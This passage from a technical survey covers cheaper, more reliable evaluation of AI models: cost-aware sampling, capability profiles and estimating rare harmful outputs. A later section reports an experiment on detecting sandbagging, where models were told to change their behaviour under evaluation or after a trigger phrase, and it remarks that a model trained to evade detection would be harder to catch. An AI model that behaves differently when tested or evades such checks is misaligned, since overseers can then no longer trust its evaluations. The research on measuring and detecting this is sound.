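On 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, the method gave no real gain at a threshold of 95 percent. The model refused nearly all the requests almost every time, and confirming that each refusal rate exceeded 95 percent took many runs regardless of the order. At thresholds of 80 percent or less, the saving was 54 to 84 percent. These savings apply to counting reliable prompts, and an evaluator who wants the average should allocate runs differently.

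### Partial credit and answer probabilities

A pass-fail result gives very little information for an agent run that may take hours. If the evaluator can see the probability that a model assigns to the correct option, one query gives p_i and removes the within-task variance. In the example with 200 tasks, this lowers the standard error from 3.2 to 2.7 points. If the evaluator runs every task in a fixed pool, the standard error falls to zero. This works only for multiple-choice questions, and only when the model's probabilities are available and it answers without reasoning first.

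Partial credit is available more often. A score between 0 and 1 never has a larger variance than a pass-fail score with the same average, and usually has a smaller one. *Beyond Outcomes* (2026) supplements the final result with automatically constructed measurements of how an agent works through a task. But partial credit usually changes the average too. An agent that passes nine of the ten checks on every task scores 90 percent with partial credit and zero if only complete solutions count.

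### When some tasks cost far more than others

Agent tasks can differ greatly in cost. At the prices given earlier, a task in SWE-bench Multimodal costs about $4 and a paper in PaperBench about $475. When costs in a pool differ this much, the evaluator should compare the benefit per extra dollar rather than per extra run.

Suppose stratum h holds a share W_h of the pool, its scores have standard deviation σ_h, and each task in it costs c_h. As in the derivation of Neyman's rule, one more draw lowers the variance by about W_h²σ_h²/n_h². A dollar buys 1/c_h draws, so it lowers the variance by W_h²σ_h²/(n_h²c_h). At the best allocation this is equal in every stratum, which means that

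n_h is proportional to W_h·σ_h/√c_h

An individual task's chance of selection should be proportional to its standard deviation divided by the square root of its cost. A task that costs 100 times as much as another with the same standard deviation should be a tenth as likely to be selected.

For example, a large pool might consist of 80 percent short tasks at $1 each and 20 percent long tasks at $100 each, all with a standard deviation of 0.5. With $2,000, proportional allocation pays for about 77 short tasks and 19 long ones, and the standard error is 5.1 points. The square-root rule gives 600 short tasks and 14 long ones, for a standard error of 3.1 points.

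As in any stratified sample, the evaluator must then weight each group's average by that group's share of the pool, here 80 and 20 percent. The 14 long tasks give only a rough estimate of the average for long tasks, since the standard error for that group alone is about 13 points.

*Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) applies the same kind of rule to choosing training examples. On artificial data with costs between 1 and 1,000, the rule reached a given error at the lowest total cost, though a rule that ignored cost needed fewer steps.

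An evaluator may not know the costs in advance, because they depend on the agent as well as the task. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, reports that agents' average cost per task ranged from $0.08 to $32 on the same 50 software tasks. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) therefore tests ways of spending a budget both when the evaluator knows a run's cost beforehand and when the evaluator learns it only afterwards. If the evaluator knows the cost beforehand, skipping every run that exceeds the remaining money leaves out expensive tasks more often than cheap ones.

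### Cheaper tests of agents

Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, compared ways of choosing tasks on ten agent benchmarks with 45 to 607 tasks each. The table gives their results for 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, as medians over 13 agents. Running the full benchmark cost about $225.

| Selection method | Cost | Error in score (points) | Failures found |
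|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $45 | 3.3 | 27 |
| Category Partition | $47 | 1.8 | 29 |
| Medium difficulty for other agents | $63 | 12.6 | 40 |
| Hardest, as rated by an AI judge | $80 | 25.8 | 53 |

*Category Partition* groups tasks by features such as their code repository and the length of their description, then takes one task from each group in turn. Its error for GPT 5.2 Codex was only 0.8 points. It had a lower median error than random sampling on seven of the ten benchmarks, but on USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random sampling. Every agent on a benchmark runs the same chosen tasks, so the study is closer to ten independent tests than to hundreds. Taking equal numbers of tasks from groups of different sizes also biases the score. A stratified random sample weighted by group size would avoid this bias.

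The judge's hard tasks are a good choice for a developer looking for failures to fix, but a very bad one for estimating the score.

Ndzomga recommends testing new agents only on tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier agents solved. This removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks on seven benchmarks, and the resulting rankings had average correlations of 0.90 to 0.99 with rankings from the full benchmarks. Predicted scores were much less reliable than the rankings, especially for agents unlike the earlier ones. Ndzomga's estimates of the money saved assume that every task costs the same. In Asgari and colleagues' data, 100 medium-difficulty tasks cost 40 percent more than 100 random ones, so the real savings are probably smaller.

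Choosing the cheapest or shortest tasks makes an agent look better than it is, which is the opposite of the bias from choosing hard tasks. In one group of SWE-bench tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed 15 percent of those with the shortest descriptions and 50 percent of those with the longest. Running more short tasks would not correct this bias. A strict time limit also changes what the test measures, because an agent that would have succeeded with more time counts as a failure. If the budget covers only short tasks, the evaluator should report the result as a score for short tasks.

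## Can a few evaluations reveal a profile across many abilities?

A capability profile divides the evaluator's test items among many domains, leaving few for each. Suppose an evaluator has 200 items, ten for each of 20 domains, and the target model succeeds on 70 percent of them. The 95 percent interval is ±6 percentage points for the overall average but ±28 for a single domain, or ±31 if the success rate in that domain is 50 percent.

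Chance alone also makes a profile look uneven. If the model's true success rate is 70 percent in all 20 domains, its highest domain score will average about 94 percent and its lowest about 42 percent. Narrowing every interval to ±10 points takes about 80 items per domain, or 1,600 in all. An evaluator with a smaller budget has to use results from some domains to help estimate the others.

### Partial pooling and correlated abilities

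*Partial pooling* moves each domain's score part of the way towards the model's overall average:

estimate = w × (score on the domain's own items) + (1 − w) × (overall average)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here σ²/n is the sampling variance of a score based on n items, and τ is the standard deviation of the model's true domain scores around its overall average. The more the true domain scores differ, the more weight each domain's own items get. The table shows the result for ten items per domain and a 70 percent success rate, assuming the overall average is known.

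| True spread between domains, τ (points) | Weight on own items | RMSE with pooling (points) | RMSE from own items alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 | 4.7 | 14.5 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 8.2 | 14.5 |
| 20 | 0.66 | 11.7 | 14.5 |

The evaluator can estimate τ² by subtracting the sampling variance from the observed variance of the 20 domain scores. This estimate is rough, with a standard error about as large as τ² itself if τ is 10 points. Earlier models' profiles can give a more stable estimate, but it applies only if the new model's profile is about as uneven as theirs.

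*Multidimensional item response theory* shares information between specific domains. It gives each model several abilities θ₁, θ₂ and so on, in place of one:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … − b)))

Each coefficient a measures how much the item depends on that ability, and b sets the item's difficulty. The evaluator also uses the reference models to estimate how strongly the abilities correlate. If two abilities have a correlation of 0.9, knowing one exactly reduces the standard deviation of the other to 44 percent of its original value. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation falls only to 87 percent, so moderate correlations are a poor substitute for more items.

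In this formula, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. On an item with a₁ = a₂ = 1 and b = 2, a model with abilities of 3 and −1 has a 50 percent chance of success, and so does a model with abilities of 1 and 1. An evaluator can't distinguish the two profiles by running more items like this. Telling them apart requires items that depend mainly on one ability.

### Filling in a table of scores

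Another approach is *matrix completion*, which recommendation systems use to predict how viewers will rate films they haven't seen. It assigns a short list of numbers to each model and to each column of the table. To predict any empty cell, it multiplies the model's list by the column's list, entry by entry, and adds up the results.

*CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a table of models and prompts. It fills in the missing scores and then corrects the predictions as AIPW does, splitting the sample so that no score is used to predict itself.

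When the targets had run a small share of the prompts on five benchmarks, including translation and software repair, the 90 percent intervals were on average over 20 percent narrower than those from a plain average. Their coverage stayed close to 90 percent. Filling in the table without the correction gave invalid intervals and sometimes increased the squared error.

CollabEval estimates one average per model, so a profile would need a separate correction in each domain. With ten items per domain, the intervals would be about ±23 points even if they were 20 percent narrower. The method's guarantee also holds only for large samples. The precision of each domain's estimate would still depend mostly on the items run in that domain.

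BenchPress gives up the correction and predicts scores on whole benchmarks that the target never ran. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with only 23 percent of the cells filled. Their method works as follows:

1. Convert percentage scores to the logarithm of the odds, and rescale every benchmark to the same mean and spread.
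2. Model each score as an overall level, plus an offset for the model, plus an offset for the benchmark, plus u₁v₁ + u₂v₂. The model has its own u₁ and u₂, and the benchmark its own v₁ and v₂.
3. Fit these numbers to the known scores, with a penalty that keeps them small.
4. Calculate the missing scores and convert them back to percentages.

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores, the median prediction error was 4.6 points. A harder test used 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. For each one, they fitted the method only to models released earlier, then gave it a few of the new model's scores, chosen at random.

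| Scores revealed | Median error (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 |
| 5 | 4.83 |
| 10 | 2.57 |

These figures make the improvement look larger than it is, because revealed scores count as predictions with zero error. If a model has 25 known scores and ten are revealed, the median error is the third-smallest of the 15 real prediction errors. Each revealed score also comes from a full benchmark, which may contain thousands of items.

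The choice of benchmarks affects the error too. With GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, the median error over the whole table was 3.93 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos picked these five using the same table, so the error for a new model is likely to be larger.

*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses the text of models' answers as well as their scores. Its method, PKPS, measures how similar two models are by comparing all pairs of their answers, giving more weight to pairs that respond to similar questions. It can therefore compare two models that never answered the same question. PKPS uses these similarities to place the models in an eight-dimensional space, then predicts the target model's score on a task from its five nearest neighbours.

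They tested it on 18 tasks from HELM with 93 models, and on 16 tasks from Every Eval Ever, a public collection of results, with 45 models. They left out all models from the target's developer. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE), in points, for each task's score.

| Method | HELM, 1 question per task | HELM, 8 questions | Every Eval Ever, 1 question | Every Eval Ever, 8 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
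| Plain average | 29.2 | 9.2 | 22.4 | 8.1 |
| PKPS | 13.7 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Weighted average of both | 12.6 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 5.0 |

The weighted average, a form of partial pooling, had the lowest error in every column. With eight questions per task on HELM, PKPS alone was already worse than the plain average. Across the HELM settings, the weighted average was closer to the true score than the plain average in 69 percent of individual cases, so a noticeable minority of the estimates got worse.

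PKPS can also predict the target's scores on tasks it has not run. With ten HELM models in the table and half the tasks observed, its error was 12.0 points, compared with 13.9 for matrix completion on the scores alone. With all 93 models, the errors were almost equal, at 10.4 and 10.5 points. The text of the answers therefore helps most when there are few other models to learn from.

### A map of described skills

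An evaluator can also assume that success rates are similar on similar skills. A language model divides a subject into skills, each with a description, and writes tasks for each one. An embedding model then places skills with similar descriptions close together, and a Gaussian process predicts the success rate on untested skills from the results on nearby skills.

The evaluator uses active learning to choose which skill to test next. Because a profile needs an estimate for every skill, the evaluator picks the skill whose testing would most reduce the average of the individual skills' variances. Bayesian quadrature instead reduces the variance of the overall average.

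A 2025 system used a language model to generate 433 mathematical skills and 11,800 tasks. After testing fewer than half of the skills, its estimates were within one percentage point (root-mean-square error) of the results from testing them all. A smaller experiment with o3-mini on 78 skills compared two rules for choosing which skill to test next. Choosing the most uncertain skill reduced prediction error about as well as choosing the skill expected to most reduce average variance, but it reduced the calculated uncertainty more slowly.

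Even running every task would measure each skill imprecisely. With about 27 tasks per skill, a 70 percent success rate has a standard error of 9 points as an estimate of the wider skill. The map also depends on similar descriptions implying similar success rates. Text similarity was a weak guide to the difficulty of single questions. Averaging over many tasks may help, but a smooth function will still understate a weakness surrounded by strengths.

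### Do abilities move together?

All of these methods depend on abilities rising and falling together across models. BenchPress's data seem to support this strongly. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two patterns explained 91 to 98 percent of the variation between models within groups that had all been tested on the same benchmarks. The larger pattern was general capability, which raised scores on all 133 benchmarks. The smaller one mostly separated coding and long-context tasks from web search and competition mathematics.

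Some of these groups were tiny, including one with six models and 13 benchmarks. The differences between six models can contain at most five independent patterns, so the two largest would explain at least 40 percent of the variation, even in random data.

The range of models matters more. BenchPress's table runs from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-5.5. If general ability varies between models with a standard deviation of 20 points, and strengths specific to a benchmark vary with a standard deviation of 5, general ability explains 94 percent of the variation in scores. Among frontier models, where the standard deviation of general ability might be only 5 points, it would explain half. A table that mixes weak and strong models therefore makes strengths specific to a benchmark look unimportant, even though they matter to a buyer choosing between frontier models.

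BenchPress uses two patterns because adding a third made predictions of hidden scores worse. This result doesn't show that models have only two abilities, because three quarters of the table is empty, which may leave too little data to estimate a third pattern even if one exists.

Another of their tests suggests that the predictions contain little information about specific domains. Removing all other benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, had no detectable effect on the error. The predictions were less reliable for models without a close match in the table, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that BenchPress can't reliably predict such models' scores.

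### How pooling hides an exception

Suppose a model succeeds on 80 percent of items in each of 19 domains but only 30 percent in chemistry. Its average over the 20 domains is 77.5 percent, and the standard deviation of its domain scores is 10.9 points. An evaluator runs ten items in each domain, and the model passes three of the ten chemistry items.

Partial pooling gives the chemistry items a weight of 0.42, so the estimate for chemistry is

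0.42 × 30 + 0.58 × 77.5 ≈ 57 percent

A credible interval from the same statistical model runs from 41 to 74 percent and does not contain the true score. If the evaluator assumes a spread of 5 points, because earlier AI models scored about equally across abilities, the estimate rises to 71 percent. Wilson's interval from the ten chemistry items alone is wide, at 11 to 60 percent, but it contains the true score and lies entirely below the AI model's average.

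The overall error does not reveal this. The table shows the RMSE in points when the evaluator knows the overall average and the spread.

| Domain | Own items only | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 14.5 | 28 |
| Each of the other 19 | 12.6 | 5.5 |
| All 20 together | 12.7 | 8.3 |

Pooling cuts the overall error by a third but nearly doubles the error in chemistry. Table completion can make the chemistry error even larger. If the evaluator never tests chemistry, the prediction will be close to 80 percent unless some reference models have a similar weakness.

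More chemistry items would correct the estimate, and 100 would lower it to about 36 percent. The evaluator can also replace the bell curve for domain scores with a distribution that allows occasional large exceptions, which pulls extreme scores less towards the average. But ten items per domain provide little evidence of how common such exceptions are.

### Profiles defined by what tasks demand

A model's profile can be built without using other models' results. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines abilities by the demands of the tasks. It introduces 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and understanding other people's beliefs, each running from 0 to 5 or more. A language model rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks on every scale. *Scales++* uses similar ratings to choose a subset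 of items, while *General Scales* uses them to define the profile itself.

For each scale, the evaluator plots the target's success rate against the level of demand and uses the curve to estimate the target's ability. In an example from the paper, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model is predicted to fail because its second ability is 2 and the task demands 4. Its high third ability does not make up for the shortfall, although it could in multidimensional item response theory.

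Two of the scales measure difficulty that has little to do with ability. One is how unusual the task is, since a model may have memorised familiar tasks. The other is the task's volume. A model that gets 95 percent of simple additions right will get all ten in a set right only about 60 percent of the time, even though the individual additions are no harder.

Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* tested 15 models and found that newer ones were generally stronger, but not on every ability. Knowledge depended heavily on model size and training, while reasoning models made clear gains in logic, abstraction and social understanding. A single score for general ability would not show these differences.

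The calculation uses no other model's scores, so an exceptional weakness isn't pulled towards an average. The scales make a profile easier to interpret, but it still needs enough items at each level of every scale. This is difficult because items that are demanding on one scale are often demanding on others. If a model fails ten items that require a lot of both chemistry and logic, we can't tell which of the two caused the failures.

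### What overlap between domains can guarantee

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, studied how many tests it takes to estimate a model's average score in each of m environments, such as different groups of users, to within a margin of ε. If the environments have no tasks in common, the number of tests can grow in proportion to m/ε², whatever method the evaluator uses, and finding only the worst environment is no easier. The proof gives the model an independent success rate in each environment, so results in one contain no information about the others. Testing a separate random sample from each environment is then close to the best possible method.

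The evaluator needs fewer items when the environments overlap, because it can draw one shared sample and reweight it for each environment with the importance weights used in active testing. V measures how far the environments are from the best shared sampling distribution. A shared sample of n items gives each environment roughly the same precision as n/(1 + V) items drawn from that environment alone.

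For 20 equal domains with no overlap, V is 19, so 200 items amount to ten per domain, as before. If 20 groups of users instead draw their prompts from the same large pool, each using a different half, V is at most 1. About 100 of the 200 items then fall in each group's half, so the interval for each group shrinks from ±28 to ±9 points.

This gain comes from the tasks and requires no assumption about the model. Pooling can still help when tasks don't overlap but abilities correlate. The theorem shows only that nobody can guarantee that gain for every possible model.

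The same paper shows that certifying that a rule holds in every case is much harder than estimating an average. Suppose there are about a million possible inputs and a model may fail on one unknown block of 261. An evaluator with 1,000 tests will miss the block at least three quarters of the time. Even a simple program can have such a flaw, so knowing that the model is small or simple does not help in general, although some types of rule are easier to check.

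### When to sample each domain separately

BenchPress has a median error of 4.6 points, the same as a random sample of about 45 items would have for a model that succeeds on 70 percent of a large pool. An evaluator who can run more than 45 items in each domain will usually get more accurate estimates by sampling each domain separately. With fewer items, a pooled estimate is usually more accurate, though it may be far off in an unusual domain.

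Separate samples are also better when a decision depends on one domain or when evaluators have a specific reason to expect an exception. For example, if a developer has trained a model heavily on software, its coding score may not predict its medical knowledge well. A hospital should then spend most of its budget on medical items, even if this makes estimates of the model's other abilities less precise.

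If nobody knows where the exceptions might be, the evaluator can test in two rounds. In the chemistry example, the evaluator first runs ten items in each domain and flags any domain with four or fewer passes. This finds the chemistry weakness 85 percent of the time, with an 11 percent chance of flagging at least one of the 19 normal domains. The evaluator then runs 100 new random items in each flagged domain and reports that score without pooling. The items have to be new because bad luck may have contributed to a flagged domain's low score in the first round.

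Smaller exceptions are much harder to find this way. If the model's success rate in chemistry were 60 percent, the first round would flag the subject only 17 percent of the time.

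## Can a few evaluations measure dangerous or rare behaviour?

A model that fails none of 300 random tests may still fail one time in 100. If its failure rate is p, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 4.9 percent for p = 1 percent and n = 300. Higher failure rates make a clean result less likely, so 300 passes rule them out at 95 percent confidence, but they don't rule out lower rates. For large n, the upper limit on the failure rate after n passes and no failures is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0.

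In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared such limits with the size of current safety benchmarks. The last column of the table is for AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests.

| True failure rate | Clean tests needed to rule it out | Chance of a clean result on 520 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 95% |

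Finding no failures on AdvBench is good evidence against a failure rate of 1 percent, but almost no evidence against a rate of one in 10,000. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that ruling out a rate of one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure.

Low rates of dangerous behaviour still matter when there are many attempts. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt, it has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies limits on the chance that an agent completes a multi-step task within a given number of attempts.

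The number of tests also has to match the claim. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful behaviour on four of 328 prompts, which gives a 95 percent interval of 0.3 to 3.1 percent. But Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt, and Kaur points out that the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate the rate per answer, which is what users experience. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes similar problems in other developers' reports, including an OpenAI result that came from repeated runs of a single task.

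Finally, the limit applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur found that benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. Most of those queries were ordinary, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks, but nobody has shown that they do.

### Finding failures without measuring their rate

Estimating how often a model fails, finding examples of failure and bounding how bad its worst behaviour could be are separate tasks. ProEval searches for failures using the same Gaussian process it uses to estimate the average score. The search considers only questions that the target model will probably fail, and runs the one with the most uncertain prediction. This steers it away from questions similar to those it has already run.

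A second version gives some of these questions to a language model as examples and asks it to write a harder one. A third version also sets a topic for the new question, favouring topics that have already produced failures while still trying others.

Huang and colleagues tested the search on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Gemini 3 Pro writing the new questions. Each run used 100 questions. The table shows the share of questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash failed and how diverse those failures were. The diversity score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the failures' spread across topics with differences in their text. The ProEval rows show results with raw text embeddings.

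| Questions | StrategyQA: failed | Diversity | GSM8K: failed | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing, random | 17.3% | 0.59 | 7.0% | 0.59 |
| Existing, ProEval | 48.0% | 0.54 | 30.0% | 0.55 |
| New, no guidance | 30.3% | 0.64 | 7.3% | 0.69 |
| New, random examples | 22.3% | 0.74 | 6.3% | 0.75 |
| New, ProEval examples | 40.3% | 0.71 | 27.7% | 0.73 |
| New, ProEval examples and topics | 26.0% | 0.74 | 31.3% | 0.73 |

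ProEval's search found about four times as many failures as random generation on mathematics, but on StrategyQA the version with topics found fewer than unguided generation. Randomly chosen examples led to equally diverse failures, so ProEval's choice of examples mainly affects how many failures it finds.

These failures are wrong answers to reasoning questions, so the experiment doesn't show that the search would find dangerous behaviour. Some of the labels are also wrong, because Gemini 3 Pro supplied the reference answers to its own questions. The researchers solved 80 of the questions themselves and found that 90 percent of its answers to them were correct.

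A search for failures doesn't measure how often a model fails. On StrategyQA, the target model failed 48 percent of the questions that ProEval picked from the pool, but only 17 percent of random ones. Importance weights could correct for this difference if every question had a known, non-zero chance of selection, but ProEval always picks the highest-ranked question. The newly written questions also have no known frequency in real use. A search that finds no failures doesn't limit how bad the worst case could be, since a better search might find some.

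### Importance sampling for rare answers

A model may occasionally give a harmful answer to a request it nearly always refuses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, with no randomness, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of them. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent.

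Importance sampling can estimate such rates with far fewer samples. The evaluator alters the model to make harmful answers common, samples from the altered model, and averages

h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

where h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the original model's probability of giving that answer, and q(x) is the altered model's. As in active testing, the weight cancels the change in sampling and makes the estimate unbiased.

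Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples. A set of 500 ordinary samples has a 95 percent chance of containing none. If the altered model makes every harmful answer 2,000 times as likely, about 100 of 500 samples will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/2,000. The estimate is 100/500 × 1/2,000, or one in 10,000, with a standard error of about 9 percent of that value. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.25 million samples for the same precision.

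The altered model needs to make every kind of harmful answer more likely. Suppose there are two kinds, each with an original probability of one in 20,000. The altered model gives the first kind 20 percent of the time but the second only once in 100,000 samples. In 99.5 percent of tests with 500 samples, the second kind never appears, and the estimate is about half the true rate. The usual standard error would not show that this estimate is too low. If the second kind appears once, its weight of 5 raises the estimate to about 1 percent, which is 100 times the true rate.

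Angell and colleagues pushed their models towards harmful answers by adding a vector to the internal activations. They then mixed in some of the original model's probabilities to limit the importance weights. The method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. This comparison is a weak check on the rarest failures, because 10,000 samples contain only one harmful answer on average at a rate of one in 10,000, and it left out requests that produced no harmful answers in those samples.

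An accurate rate of harmful answers for one prompt may not apply to a slightly different one. Rewording a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised Llama 3.1 8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28 percent. This was the most harmful of 25 rewordings, none of them written as an attack.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, alter the model's weights instead of its activations. They tested events as rare as one in a billion, choosing ones whose true probabilities they could estimate independently. At probabilities below one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling at estimating how likely particular tokens were to appear in an answer. But with 128 samples from GPT-2 Small, 95 percent of estimates for such rare events were accurate only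 to within a factor of about 16. The larger of the two models tested had 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

Another approach, *multilevel splitting*, breaks a rare event into more common steps. A one-in-a-million event might consist of six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has happened. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used it to estimate how often random inputs would make very small models produce a particular token. Importance sampling over the inputs often found no input that produced the token, and so estimated zero. Splitting was generally more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but a method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates counted much more.

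In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) repeatedly move samples towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure, so they don't have to build an altered model. Their method still uses the model's internal activations, so an outside tester who can only send prompts can't use it.

Errors in judging the answers matter more as failures get rarer. If an automated judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a true failure rate of one in 10,000 will look like 11 in 10,000 under ordinary sampling.

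### Extrapolating from near-failures

Importance sampling estimates the failure probability for a prompt the evaluator already has. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead predicts how likely the behaviour is on the worst prompt a model will meet in use. The method estimates the probability p that each test prompt produces the behaviour and converts it to a score of −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of very high and very low values, suggests that the highest scores often lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to rarer prompts.

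Suppose one prompt in 100 scores above −2.2, a failure probability of 0.012 percent, and one in 1,000 scores above −1.8, a failure probability of 0.24 percent. If the score rises by 0.4 with every tenfold increase in rarity, the worst of 100,000 prompts should score about −1.0, a failure probability of 6.6 percent.

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful response among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, mostly for instructions on making dangerous substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72 percent of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same information.

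The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Even when they do, it can miss a rare kind of prompt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

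They trace the errors to noise in the highest scores, a tail that curves away from the fitted line, and kinds of prompt missing from the test. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 percent of prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, so the line was fitted without them, but a simulated deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one.

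Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model until its worst failures are easier to forecast. This reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 in that experiment. However, they warn that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer.

Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case accurately, using 30 percent of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the other 70 percent. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both groups. The test therefore shows that the method can predict results for new wordings of the same requests, but doesn't show whether it can do so for new kinds of request.

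### Item response theory on safety benchmarks

Many safety benchmarks measure more common behaviour, such as whether a model refuses openly harmful requests. Structured methods are more likely to work on these benchmarks, because earlier models differ on many of the items. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* fitted 2PL curves to the results of 192 chat models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. Each model answered each item once, and an answer counted as a success if the benchmark rewarded it.

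Calibration needed care even with this many models. The researchers fitted the curves separately to two halves of the models. The 25 AdvBench items that were most discriminating in one half kept only 28 percent of their estimated discrimination in the other. Adding prior assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 68 percent.

The researchers then compared abilities across benchmarks, using the 134 models with complete results. A single underlying ability explained 47 percent of the variation, two explained 69 percent and three explained 77 percent. They settled on three:

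| Ability | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC |

The evidence for at least two abilities is strong, but some statistical checks did not support a third. The abilities' names only describe which benchmarks are grouped together.

Models score well on OR-Bench-Hard by answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on it, with correlations of −0.67 to −0.77. A plain average of all eight benchmarks therefore combines scores that tend to move in opposite directions, and adding more benchmarks of harmful requests would favour models that refuse too much. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging raised the correlation between the model ranking based on 25 random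 items and the full ranking from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any method of choosing items produced.

Short tests also worked fairly well. Fixed 25-item tests of the three abilities had RMSEs of 4.7, 4.1 and 6.5 points, compared with 6.2, 4.8 and 6.7 for random items. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, ten adaptively chosen items gave 18 to 34 percent lower error than ten random ones. With 25 items, the advantage shrank to between 4 and 21 percent. With 50, random items did at least as well as adaptively chosen ones on five of the eight benchmarks.

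The paper's main saving of 97 to 99 percent comes from using ten items instead of the full benchmark. Ten random items would save as much, so the benefit of item response theory is its lower error. All these tests also held out models at random, so they tested interpolation.

### Can the pattern of answers reveal changed behaviour?

*Person-fit statistics* measure how unusual a model's pattern of successes is for its estimated ability. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of passing one item and a 10 percent chance of passing another. It has an 81 percent chance of passing only the easy item and a 1 percent chance of passing only the hard one, although both results give the same raw score.

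*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested whether this could reveal *sandbagging*, which here means acting more cautiously than usual during a test. The researchers told models in the system prompt that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models were told to do this on every HarmBench item, some only in their weakest category of harm, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. They set the detection threshold to flag 10 percent of ordinary models.

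| Where the model changed its behaviour | Runs flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 90% |
| After a trigger phrase | 97% |
| Every item | 35% |

Person-fit often misses a model that is more cautious on every item, because such a model looks like an ordinary one with higher ability. Comparing the model's ability on 40 items with an earlier estimate caught 84 percent of these cases. Together, the two checks caught 94 to 97 percent of each type.

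A third check tests whether an online service is still running the same model by comparing its individual answers with stored ones. With 500 items for each of 16 services, the check correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models.

A person-fit flag alone is weak evidence of sandbagging. If one model in 100 sandbags, and person-fit catches 90 percent of those but also flags about 10 percent of the others, only about one in 12 flagged models is sandbagging. The experiment used models that followed a simple instruction, and a model trained to avoid detection could be much harder to catch.

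### Safety failures that break the assumptions

Structured methods learn most from items on which earlier models differ. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* removed 188 items that had no valid answers or gave the same result for every model. This is sensible for comparing models, but a new danger might appear on an item that every earlier model handled safely. When ProEval uses reference scores, its prediction for such an item stays the same even after an observed failure.

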